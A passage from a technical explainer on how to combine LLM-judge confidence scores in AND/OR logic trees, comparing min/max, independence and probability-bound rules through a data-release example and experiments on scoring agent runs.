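Suppose the office releases a file when the root's score is at least a threshold t. It could make the same decisions without combining scores. It would mark each leaf "yes" if its score is at least t and "no" otherwise, then apply the release rule to those answers as ordinary logic.

| Threshold | No identifiers (0.95) | Consent (0.60) | Grouping (0.85) | Rule applied to the answers | Root score of 0.85 |
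|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | yes | yes | yes | release | above |
| 0.80 | yes | no | yes | release | above |
| 0.90 | yes | no | no | do not release | below |

The two methods always agree, because the lowest of several scores reaches t exactly when all of them do, and the highest reaches t exactly when at least one does. This holds at every node, so the methods agree from the leaves up to the root.

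A NOT higher up in the tree breaks the pattern, because 1 − x reaches t when x is at most 1 − t. Moving every NOT down to the leaves fixes this. In the eligibility formula for clinical trials, NOT (E₁ OR E₂) becomes (NOT E₁) AND (NOT E₂), and min/max gives both versions the same score. An exclusion criterion that scores 0.30 then becomes a leaf that scores 0.70, which is below a threshold of 0.80, so the patient does not pass automatically.

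So only the order of the scores matters. If a judge is overconfident in the same way on every leaf, correcting every score the same way changes the root's score but not the ranking of the files. Squaring all three leaf scores, for example, also squares the root's score, from 0.85 to 0.72. An office that can't calibrate its judge can still rank its files and choose a threshold that gives the privacy officer a manageable number of files. But the scores have to be comparable between leaves, or the maximum may come from the wrong leaf.

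Because the minimum uses only the order of the scores, it can also pass a file that is less likely to meet its conditions than one it fails. With a threshold of 0.80, a file whose two required conditions score 0.80 and 0.80 passes, and one with 0.79 and 0.99 fails. If the scores are calibrated and the two conditions are independent, the probability of meeting both is 0.64 for the first file and 0.78 for the second.

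### Errors don't grow on the way up

If every leaf score is off by at most e, then under min/max the root score is off by at most e, however large the tree is. At an AND, the child whose correct score is lowest has an actual score at most e higher than that. The minimum can't be above any child's score, so it is at most e too high. The same argument with the actual and correct scores swapped shows that it is at most e too low. The proof for the maximum at an OR is similar, and negation (1 − x) doesn't change the size of an error.

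Small errors in leaf scores compound when the scores are multiplied. If ten leaves under an AND should each score 0.95 but score 0.90, the minimum drops by 0.05, while the product drops five times as much, from 0.60 to 0.35.

The minimum is the only t-norm with this property. Every t-norm gives T(1, 1) = 1. If both scores fall from 1 to x, each has moved by 1 − x, so the result may fall by no more than 1 − x, which means T(x, x) is at least x. It also can't be more than T(x, 1) = x. T(x, x) therefore equals x, and the minimum is the only t-norm that leaves every score unchanged when it is combined with itself. Kreinovich, in *Min and Max Are the Only Continuous &-, v-Operations for Finite Logics*, derives both the minimum and the maximum for scales made of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", by requiring that gradual changes in the parts lead to gradual changes in the whole.

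The guarantee only keeps the root close to the min/max score that perfect leaf scores would produce, but that score can be far from the truth. If ten independent conditions each hold with a probability of 0.95, perfect leaf scores give a minimum of 0.95, although all ten hold together only 60% of the time. Also, e is the error of the worst leaf, so if the judge misreads one document and gives 0.95 where 0.05 was right, e is 0.90 and the guarantee barely limits the root score.

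### The root's score belongs to a leaf

Min and max each return one of their inputs, so the root's score is always the score of some leaf (or 1 minus it, if there is a NOT in between). In the office's tree, the root takes its 0.85 from the OR, its lower-scoring child, and the OR takes it from the grouping leaf, its higher-scoring child. A log entry could read "0.85, set by cell size", which would tell the privacy officer where the number came from. A product of 34 leaf scores can't be traced to one leaf in this way, because every leaf contributes a little.

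With the other two scores fixed, the grouping score g can move the root only between 0.60 and 0.95, because the root is min(0.95, max(0.60, g)). If a better check raises g from 0.85 to 0.92, the root also rises to 0.92. If g goes above 0.95, the root stays at 0.95, the identifier leaf's score. If g falls below 0.60, the root stays at 0.60, the consent leaf's score.

Tracing works less well when scores are bunched, because several leaves may share the root's score and the software then has to choose one or list them all. The leaf that sets the score also may not be the one with the mistake. If the judge has missed a column of phone numbers and scored the identifier leaf 0.95, the log still points to the cell-size leaf.

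### What the rule gets wrong

The most common complaint about the minimum is that it ignores how many leaves have low confidence. Suppose one file has nine leaves at 0.99 and one at 0.70, and another has ten leaves at 0.70. Taking the minimum at an AND gives both files 0.70. If the scores are calibrated and the conditions are independent, the first file has a 64% chance of meeting all ten conditions, and the second has less than a 3% chance.

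Defenders of the minimum can answer that the leaves of one tree are rarely independent, because the same model reads the same paperwork for all of them. If all ten doubts come from one ambiguous page, resolving that page may resolve them all, so 0.70 could be about right for the second file. This argument holds only to the extent that the doubts share a cause, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they do. A simple improvement is to break ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest and so on, which puts the file with ten doubts first in the review queue, but a threshold of 0.70 would still treat both files alike.

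Min/max also gives the wrong score to some statements that are always false or always true. "The file contains names and does not contain names" is always false, but it scores min(x, 1 − x), where x is the score for "the file contains names". That is 0.5 when x is 0.5. "The file contains names or it does not" is always true, but it also scores 0.5 when x is 0.5. Klement and colleagues show that min and max are the only AND and OR that give the same score to both versions of the office's rule, and to the corresponding rewrites with AND and OR exchanged, so any method that keeps those scores equal has this flaw.

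Nobody would put a bare contradiction in a tree, but rules often treat two cases differently. Say the office requires a data-use agreement if people consented and an ethics waiver if they did not:

(consent AND agreement) OR (NOT consent AND waiver)

The agreement and the waiver are both in the folder and each score 0.95, but consent scores 0.5. Both branches and the root then score 0.5, although the file is almost certainly fine whichever way the consent question is answered. The office can avoid this by asking a single question about whether the paperwork that applies to the file is complete, or by adding a branch for files that have both documents.

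Another t-norm, the Łukasiewicz t-norm, would score the contradiction correctly but can score a long AND too low. It adds the n scores, subtracts n − 1, and returns 0 if the result is negative. The contradiction gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But an AND of ten leaves at 0.90 also gets 9 − 9 = 0, so ten fairly confident answers would count as a certain no.

Possibilistic logic deals with contradictions by keeping two numbers for every statement. Its possibility is the plausibility of the most plausible situation in which it is true. Its certainty is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026), a paper on combining evaluation scores, cites a 2025 survey by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade for the principle that a conclusion in this logic is only as certain as its weakest premise. So the certainty of an AND is the minimum of its parts' certainties. The certainty of an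 OR is at least the maximum of its parts' certainties, but it can be higher. If nothing is known about consent, "they consented" and "they did not" both have a certainty of 0, yet "they consented or they did not" has a certainty of 1. The possibility of an OR is exactly the maximum of its parts' possibilities, while the possibility of an AND is at most the minimum. Possibilistic logic therefore supports taking the minimum at AND for certainty and the maximum at OR for possibility, so a tree that applies both rules to a single score per node has to treat a bound as exact at either its ANDs or its ORs.

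The objection with the most practical weight is that the maximum favours whichever alternative the judge is most overconfident about. Suppose a rule has five alternative conditions, all of them false for a given file, and the judge has a 5% chance of scoring any false one above 0.9. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

so a judge that is wrong once in twenty on each leaf passes such files almost once in four. With ten alternatives the figure is 40%. The danger is real because LLM judges do make mistakes with high confidence.

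The false pass rate is lower if the judge's mistakes tend to occur together, and falls to 5% if the judge wrongly accepts all five alternatives on the same files. Changing the OR operator doesn't help. The maximum is the smallest of the OR operators that mirror a t-norm, so the independence rule would pass every file that the maximum passes, and more. An average would pass fewer files but would also reject some that qualify, because one true alternative at 0.95 and four false ones at 0.05 average 0.23.

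A stricter test works better for long lists of alternatives. To keep the overall false pass rate at 5%, the office would need a threshold that each false alternative passes only about 1% of the time. It could also have a second model check the highest-scoring alternative, which takes one extra call because the maximum identifies the leaf to check.

The reverse problem occurs at an AND, where one score that is too low is enough to send a good file to a person. If ten conditions are all true and the judge has an independent 5% chance of scoring each one too low, about 40% of good files go to a person. These errors waste the officer's time but don't release anything by mistake.

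### The minimum as a declared default

Gilda and Gilda discuss language models that are scored on several tests. They don't claim that the minimum is always right, but they object that evaluators usually average the scores without saying that this is a choice. In one example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average of 0.79 makes the model look competent, while the minimum of 0.41 shows its weakness in factuality. Gilda and Gilda call the gap between the average and the minimum "trust inflation".

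They place both methods in one family, the ordered weighted averages, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. The scores are sorted from highest to lowest, s₁ to sₙ, and each position has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

OWA = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights belong to positions in the ranking, so the lowest score gets the last weight whichever test it comes from. A pessimism parameter, ρ, sums up how far the weights lean towards the low end:

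ρ = 1 − [(n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁] / (n − 1)

For the four scores above, some choices of weights give these results:

| Weights, from highest score to lowest | ρ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (minimum) | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0, 0, ½, ½ | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ (mean) | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| ½, 0, 0, ½ | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (maximum) | 0 | 0.95 |

Gilda and Gilda ask evaluators to state ρ openly. They recommend the minimum by default where safety is at stake, because they think overestimating reliability does more harm there than underestimating it. One objection is that a model strong on nine tests out of ten would receive only its worst score. They reply that an evaluator may choose a lower ρ and say so. Stating ρ isn't quite enough with more than two scores, and evaluators would have to publish the weights. In the table, two sets of weights with the same ρ of 0.5 give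 combined scores that differ by 0.11.

Ranking models by their minimum score instead of their average can change the order a great deal. On HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests, none of the five best models by average score is among the five best by minimum score, and one model moves 21 places. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is more useful, and Gilda and Gilda say that their position has not been validated empirically on a large scale.

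For a tree, Gilda and Gilda's most useful idea is a test for when to take the minimum. The minimum applies when scores are serial, meaning that a failure on one undermines the meaning of another. For example, a fluent answer is no use if it is false, so a high fluency score shouldn't make up for a low factuality score. Scores are parallel when they measure separate things that fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish, and for these they prefer a probabilistic combination. Averaging is a poor choice at an AND node in either case. If the identifier leaf scores 0.05 and the other branch 0.95, the average is 0.50, and a file that almost certainly contains names would look uncertain.

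They also propose a ceiling for each type of evidence, such as 0.70 for ratings by LLM judges and 0.95 for controlled human evaluations. If AND takes the minimum, a single LLM-judged condition would then cap the whole AND at 0.70. In the office's tree, 0.95 and 0.85 would both become 0.70, and so would the root. The ceiling is a reasonable warning against trusting the number too much, but it harms human review because every file with strong scores would tie at 0.70, and the officer could no longer tell which to check first.

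Certus (Diemert and Weber, 2025), a small programming language for assurance cases, lets engineers declare at each node how the children's confidence determines the parent's. A colleague can then read the rule and dispute it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a car's cruise control is safe. Engineers express confidence in words, each of which stands for a fuzzy set. "High", for example, fully covers the range from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers the values on either side, down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. Instead of writing their own rule, engineers can use a built-in one that averages the children on a scale of whole numbers and rounds down, so that "medium" and "very low" give "low".

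In Diemert and Weber's worked example, the top claim about an adaptive cruise control depends on two others: that the system behaves well within its known scope, and that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second claim is at least "high", the top claim takes its confidence from the first. Otherwise it takes the minimum of the two. With "very high" for the first claim and "high" for the second, the result is "very high", which is above the minimum. Diemert and Weber argue that once engineers have ruled out unknown interactions with reasonable confidence, the rest depends on the system's known behaviour. Gilda and Gilda would object that no conclusion can be more reliable than its least-supported premise. Certus at least makes the disagreement visible, although Diemert and Weber have not yet tested whether practitioners find it usable or trust its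 results.

Gilda and Gilda's objection also shows a limit to their own case. If an AND can't be more reliable than its weakest part, then the minimum is the highest score it can have. The minimum is more cautious than an average, but Klement and colleagues show that every other t-norm gives the same score or a lower one. Switching to the minimum is therefore safer for an office that would otherwise average its leaves, but riskier for one that would otherwise multiply them. If ten separate conditions each score 0.95, the minimum gives a root score of 0.95, even though the chance that the file meets all ten may be only 60%.

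## What probability theory allows

When ten conditions under an AND each score 0.95, the probability that all ten hold can be anything from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how often they fail in the same files. Suppose 100 files have these scores and each condition is false in exactly five of them. If the same five files fail every condition, the other 95 pass. If each condition fails in a different five files, only 50 pass. If the failures are independent, about 60 pass. Narrowing the range requires some knowledge of how the failures overlap.

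### The Fréchet bounds

The same reasoning gives limits for any set of truth scores, read as probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

AND: from max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) to the lowest p
OR: from the highest p to min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, proved that no tighter limits exist without further information. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) write in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that George Boole already knew the limits for AND in 1854.

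Every file that meets all the conditions also meets the least likely one, so an AND can't be more probable than that condition. An AND fails only if at least one condition fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). The probability of an AND is therefore at least 1 minus this sum, or at least 0 if the result is negative. An OR holds whenever its most likely condition holds, so it is at least as probable as that condition. It can't be more probable than the sum of the conditions' probabilities, and it equals that sum when no file meets more than one condition.

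| Tree | Lowest possible | Min/max rule | Independence rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of ten leaves at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| OR of ten leaves at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The office's tree | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.893 | 0.95 |

The minimum is the highest value that probability theory allows at an AND, and the maximum is the lowest value it allows at an OR. Min/max is therefore conservative only at an OR. If the office releases files based on the root score, the high value at an AND can let a bad file out, while the low value at an OR can hold back a good one. A rule with many required conditions and few alternatives gets an optimistic score overall.

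Min/max gives an OR the lowest probability its inputs allow, so a NOT above that OR gets the highest. Suppose a clinical trial has ten exclusion criteria and a patient scores 0.05 on each. The maximum is 0.05, so min/max gives the patient a 0.95 chance of avoiding all ten. The true chance could be as low as 0.50.

In the office's tree, the OR of consent (0.60) and grouping (0.85) lies between 0.85 and 1. The root's lower limit is then 0.95 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.80, and its upper limit is 0.95. The min/max score of 0.85 falls inside this range because it uses the lowest possible value for the OR and then the highest possible value for the AND. Unless we know how consent and grouping are related, the consent score doesn't narrow the range, since grouping alone already puts the OR between 0.85 and 1.

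### When the minimum and maximum are exact

The minimum is exact for two conditions when the less likely one implies the other. Suppose "the folder contains a data-use agreement" scores 0.90 and "both parties signed the data-use agreement in the folder" scores 0.70. The second statement can't be true unless the first is, so the chance that both are true is exactly 0.70 and the chance that at least one is true is 0.90. With more leaves, the least likely condition under an AND has to imply all the others, while under an OR each of the others has to imply the most likely one.

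*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) matches formulas for combining probabilities to the situations where they apply. For two events with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, it gives the chance that at least one occurs as 0.80 if one event contains the other, 0.86 if they are independent, and 1 if they overlap as little as possible.

Min/max is also exact at every node if each file has a hidden number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each condition holds when that number is at or below its leaf's score. A less likely condition then always implies the more likely ones. In the office's tree, every file with consent would also have sufficient grouping, and every file with sufficient grouping would be free of identifiers. Sufficient grouping plausibly does imply that a file has no identifiers, because a table of group counts has little room for names, but there is no obvious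 reason why consent would imply sufficient grouping.

No hidden number of this kind can exist if a tree contains both a condition and its negation. For example, min/max gave 0.5 for the rule that requires an agreement if there is consent and a waiver if there isn't. A file can fail this rule only if at least one of the two documents is missing. Each document is present with probability 0.95, so the chance of that is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The probability that the file passes is therefore at least 0.90, which makes 0.5 impossible.

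### The independence rule

Two conditions are independent if learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the other. The probabilities then combine as follows:

AND = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
OR = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The second formula follows from the first, because an OR fails only if every condition under it fails. For the office:

OR = 1 − 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.94
root = 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893

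If the conditions tend to hold together (positive dependence), an AND is more probable than the product of their probabilities, and an OR is less probable than it would be under independence. Ferson and colleagues put the AND between the product and the minimum of the probabilities, and the OR between the maximum and the independence value. If one condition makes the other less likely (negative dependence), an AND falls below the product and an OR rises above the independence value.

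Consent and grouping could well be negatively dependent. A research team that has everyone's consent may see no need to group the data, while a team without consent has a strong reason to. The probability of the OR would then be between 0.94 and 1, so the maximum of 0.85 would be too low.

If the office has past files with known answers, it can measure the dependence instead of guessing. For two conditions with probabilities a and b, a correlation r between them fixes the chance that both hold:

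P(both) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The chance that at least one is true is then a + b − P(both). For consent and grouping, a correlation of 0.3 gives an OR of 0.89, and a correlation of −0.2 gives about 0.98. Given these two probabilities, the correlation can only be between −0.34 and 0.51. At those limits, the OR reaches its Fréchet bounds of 1 and 0.85, respectively.

With three or more leaves, correlations between pairs no longer determine the answer, but they can still narrow the range. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) examines this problem for systems that work only if all their components do. If four components each work 75% of the time, the Fréchet lower bound on their joint success rate is 0, which is correct but useless. The paper also warns that assuming independence can overstate how often all the components work. As a compromise, it records how often components succeed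 together. In one test, this raised the lower bound on the joint success rate to 0.41, compared with 0.25 from pairs alone.

### A leaf used twice

Suppose an LLM drafts the office's rule in its longer form:

(no identifiers AND consent) OR (no identifiers AND grouping)

A new file scores 0.6 for "no identifiers" and 0.9 for each of the other two leaves. Applying the independence rule node by node gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for each AND and 1 − 0.46² = 0.79 for the OR. But a file that contains identifiers fails both branches, so the root's probability can't exceed 0.6. If the three leaves are independent, the exact value is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.594.

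The calculation treats the second copy of the identifier leaf as a separate chance that the file is free of names. With five such branches, the score would rise to 0.98, although the chance that the file contains names would still be 40%. Min/max gives 0.6 however many branches there are, because repeating a leaf doesn't change a minimum.

A repeated leaf also loosens the Fréchet bounds. If we calculate the bounds one node at a time, each AND lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so the OR lies between 0.5 and 1. If we first merge the two copies of the repeated leaf, giving "no identifiers AND (consent OR grouping)", the bounds for the whole tree are 0.5 to 0.6. Ferson and colleagues note that bounds calculated node by node always contain the right answer, but are guaranteed to be the tightest possible only if no leaf repeats.

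Some rules can't be rearranged to remove the repeat. The office can then split the calculation into two cases, one where the repeated leaf is true and one where it is false:

P(root) = p × P(root if the leaf is true) + (1 − p) × P(root if the leaf is false)

In the rule about agreements and waivers, the root depends only on the agreement if people consented, and only on the waiver if they did not. The result is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.95. This is a weighted average, the method that *Every pooling rule has its world* assigns to combining alternative cases. Each additional repeated leaf doubles the number of cases, so this calculation suits trees with only a few repeats.

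Software can catch a leaf that is repeated word for word, but an LLM may also write two leaves that overlap in meaning. Multiplying their scores then counts the same doubt twice. King and colleagues sampled 300 of their trees and had LLMs check whether one sibling claim implied or contradicted another. On average, 3% to 23% of the pairs failed this check, depending on the benchmark and the models involved.

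The checks also found sub-claims that their parent claim didn't strictly need. In trees that a small Qwen model drafted for office-software tasks, only 42% to 64% of the sub-claims passed as necessary, depending on which LLM did the checking. This also undermines the bounds, because the root can be more probable than the minimum if a condition isn't required.

### Why LLM judgements depend on each other

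The same model usually judges all the leaves of a tree from the same set of documents. Suppose it finds a consent form and a data-use agreement in one folder and scores each 0.90, and its only doubt is whether the folder belongs to this dataset. Both conditions hold if it does and fail if it doesn't, so the chance that both hold is 0.90, and so is the chance that at least one holds. Assuming independence would give 0.81 for both and 0.99 for at least one, so an OR would put the chance of failure at 0.01 instead of 0.10.

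Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. A fire or flood, for example, can disable several safety systems at once. Ferson and colleagues cite a handbook which warns that such causes often matter more than random faults in individual parts. In a tree of LLM judgements, a misread date or a bad scan could similarly make several judgements wrong at once.

A judge's general strictness or leniency can also make its scores too low or too high across all the leaves. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 was a strict judge of coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Other models tended to accept partial evidence as full compliance.

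Human raters also show a halo effect, in which a good impression on one question raises the scores on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay marking. After a statistical model had accounted for the writers' ability, the remaining correlation between one judge's scores for different traits of the same essay averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The exact figure means little because it depends heavily on how the model is fitted. For the same human raters, the correlation was between 0 and 0.26 under one fit and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another.

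Using a different model for each leaf might seem to solve the problem, but models from different companies share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

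effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Their main panel of ten smaller models and prompts had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges, an even lower figure. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence.

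These panels had several models answer the same question, whereas a tree usually has one model answer several questions, so the correlations don't directly apply to a tree. They do show that changing the model removes less of the dependence than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

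Some evidence suggests that models share few of their errors. In the study of rubric judges, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. But even that can be more overlap than chance would produce. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and err independently, both will be wrong on only about 5% of the questions that at least one gets wrong.

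Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made many more mistakes. On the same pairs, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

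Unrelated models can make the same errors if they read the same documents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates the effect for nine voters who each err 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2% of cases. If misleading evidence in one case in ten raises each voter's error rate to 90%, the majority is wrong in 12% of cases, and even unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time.

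Most of this evidence suggests positive dependence, at least in the judges' errors. If so, the independence rule will tend to score an AND too low and an OR too high, while min/max does the opposite. For ten required conditions at 0.95, the best estimate would lie between 0.60 and 0.95. The conditions themselves can still be negatively dependent, as with consent and grouping.

### Asking conditional questions

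The chain rule of probability handles dependence without assuming anything about it:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)
P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B, given not A)

In practice, the judge answers the second question while assuming an answer to the first. For the two documents in one folder, the second prompt under an AND would be "Assume the people consented. Is there a data-use agreement?" That implies the folder is the right one, so the agreement should score close to 1 and the AND should be close to 0.90. Under an OR, the prompt would start with "Assume the people did not consent". The folder must then be the wrong one, so the agreement should score close to 0 and the OR is also near 0.90.

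This doesn't need extra calls. Each leaf still gets one prompt, and because the assumptions are hypothetical, the software can send all the prompts at once. However, the model may be unable to reason from an assumption that contradicts the documents it is given. King and colleagues set out the method for ANDs but chose the plain product, partly because the questions become more complex and the result may depend on their order. The order would make no difference if the answers were perfect, so an office could ask a few pairs in both orders. A large gap between the results would suggest that the model's conditional scores are unreliable.

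### Reporting a range

The office can also keep the range and compare it with the threshold, as it would for a missing consent form. The example file passes a threshold of 0.80 and fails one of 0.96 however the judgements depend on each other, so their dependence is worth investigating only if the threshold lies between the two bounds.

The lower bound is useful for large trees only when the scores are very high. Twenty leaves at 0.95 under an AND have a lower bound of 0. A tree with 34 required leaves reaches a lower bound of 0.80 only if its scores average at least 0.994. An office that used the lower bound to decide which cases to review would send nearly every large tree to a human reviewer.

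Ferson and colleagues nevertheless argue that the default should be "no assumption rather than an independence assumption", since a precise number based on unjustified independence is wishful thinking. They also show that a little knowledge about dependence can narrow the range, using the example of a pressure tank that can rupture through various failures of six components. Assuming independence throughout gives a risk of about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the tank is used, while assuming nothing about dependence gives 3 to 14 in 100,000. If the analyst assumes independence for some parts, perfect dependence for two others, a known correlation for the pressure switch and nothing about the rest, the range is 3.499 to 3.504 in 100,000. Without the correlation for the pressure switch, the upper limit rises to 13.5 in 100,000.

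Nearly all the uncertainty about the tank came from one node, and the office can look for such a node in its own tree. If the identifier leaf is independent of the rest but the link between consent and grouping is unknown, the root's probability lies between 0.81 and 0.95. If consent and grouping are independent but their link to the identifier leaf is unknown, it lies between 0.89 and 0.94. The office should therefore ask its conditional question at the OR, which joins consent and grouping, because the unknown link there leaves the wider range.

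Software can do this bookkeeping. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) describes how to calculate lower and upper limits through ANDs and ORs in a logic-programming language, using formulas that depend on the type of correlation at each step. Finding the tightest limits is harder when leaves repeat. One exact method is linear programming, which assigns an unknown probability to every combination of true and false leaves and finds the lowest and highest root probabilities that fit the scores. The number of combinations doubles with each added leaf, from 8 for three leaves to about 17 billion for 34. Looser limits take only about four calculations per leaf, according to Ferson and colleagues.

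A narrow range can still be wrong, because the bounds treat the leaf scores as correct. Ranges based on disagreement between models have a similar weakness. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Agent Debate via Logical Credal Networks*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) compute a probability range for each answer from a debate between several models, and propose human review when the range is wide. They found that if all the models accept a false premise early on, the range stays narrow and the answer looks safe.

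### Belief functions and subjective logic

Belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, represent missing evidence separately instead of showing it as a score near 0.5. They assign part of the total weight to "true" and part to "false", and leave the rest uncommitted. People who assess safety cases, a kind of assurance case, have used this approach for years.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) allows only support and uncertainty at the leaves, so a confidence of 0.75 leaves 0.25 as uncertainty instead of counting it against the claim. Two alternative arguments with confidences of 0.75 and 0.50 combine to 0.875, the same result as the independence rule. For arguments that are needed together, the paper uses a softer AND that weights each part, so the failure of a minor part lowers confidence without reducing it to zero. This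 softer AND suits a judgement about overall safety, but not a hard requirement such as the office's ban on identifiers.

Subjective logic is a more general system of the same kind. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use it to give every claim a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

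b = r / (r + s + 2)
d = s / (r + s + 2)
u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The probability is normally b plus half of u. It is 0.5 both when the office has no evidence about consent, where u is 1, and when it has 49 pieces of evidence for consent and 49 against, where u is only 0.02.

Dependence is still a problem when uncertainty is kept separate. The AND and OR of subjective logic that Herd and colleagues use require independent opinions, meaning ones based on separate evidence. Two leaves scored from the same folder don't qualify, even if their conditions have nothing else in common. To combine several opinions about one claim, subjective logic offers cumulative fusion, which adds up independent evidence and lowers the uncertainty, and averaging fusion, which is for opinions that share evidence. If two LLMs read the same consent form, averaging is the right choice because the second reading adds no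 new evidence.

The evidence counts are also hard to obtain from an LLM. Sampling the model ten times and counting its answers, say r = 7 yeses and s = 3 noes, would lower u to 0.17, but the model reads the same form each time, so the answers shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

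## How the rules compare in experiments

When ten required conditions each have a confidence of 0.95, the product rule gives 0.60 and the minimum rule gives 0.95. Probability theory allows both values, so it takes an experiment to find out which is usually closer to the true probability. In one such experiment, King and colleagues applied eight rules to the same trees with the same leaf scores, so any difference in the results comes from the rule alone.

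### Building and scoring the trees

In the Confidence Reasoning Graphs method, the model that drafts the tree can either split a claim into sub-claims or restate a general claim in terms of the task, without making it weaker or stronger. For the agent that had to fix an averaging function, the claim that the bug is gone becomes the claim that the loop now covers every item exactly once. The prompt also defines success for each type of work. For office software, for example, this means that the agent must achieve the user's main objective, keep the system's records consistent and follow its policies.

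When the model scores a leaf, it sees a shortened record that ends at the last step cited in the leaf's evidence. An event that the evidence omits is unlikely to affect the score, which caused the error in the support-case example. The leaf prompt also includes a warning not to treat a missing check as proof of failure.

The root score is the product of the leaf scores. In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The leaves for steps such as creating the case, linking a survey and notifying the employee each scored between 0.93 and 0.96, and their product was 0.71. The remaining leaves, which were claims about consistent records and policies, lowered the root score to 0.58. Their scores multiply to about 0.82, and none of them can be lower than that product, so taking the minimum over the whole tree would have given at least 0.80. The agent had succeeded, so in this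 case the minimum would have been closer to the correct result.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by three agents. They used SWE-Bench Verified, EnterpriseOps-Gym (tasks in office software) and SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions for the skills involved). They compared the tree with a direct score, where the same model reads the run and states a single confidence.

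| Benchmark (success rate) | Model | Direct score: ECE | Direct score: AUROC | Tree: ECE | Tree: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (73%) | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (73%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
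| SkillsBench (49%) | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| SkillsBench (49%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

The tree improved calibration in every row. It clearly improved ranking for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose direct scores were almost useless for ranking, but not for the smaller Qwen model. On further SWE-Bench Verified runs by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, the Qwen trees again had a lower ECE than direct scores (0.05 and 0.11, against 0.19 for both). However, they ranked the Claude Code runs worse, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.64.

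Extra computation did not produce the same gain. Sampling ten verdicts per run and using the share of "successful" verdicts as the score gave an ECE of 0.24 to 0.45. Letting the model reason for longer about the tree and its leaves roughly doubled the amount of text but left the ECE at 0.08.

### Eight rules on the same trees

The comparison uses separate development runs scored by Qwen. In these runs, three agents each attempted 64 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym and 64 from SWE-Smith, a set of synthetic software repairs. Two of the rules use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. One takes it at every node, and the other takes it once over all the leaves.

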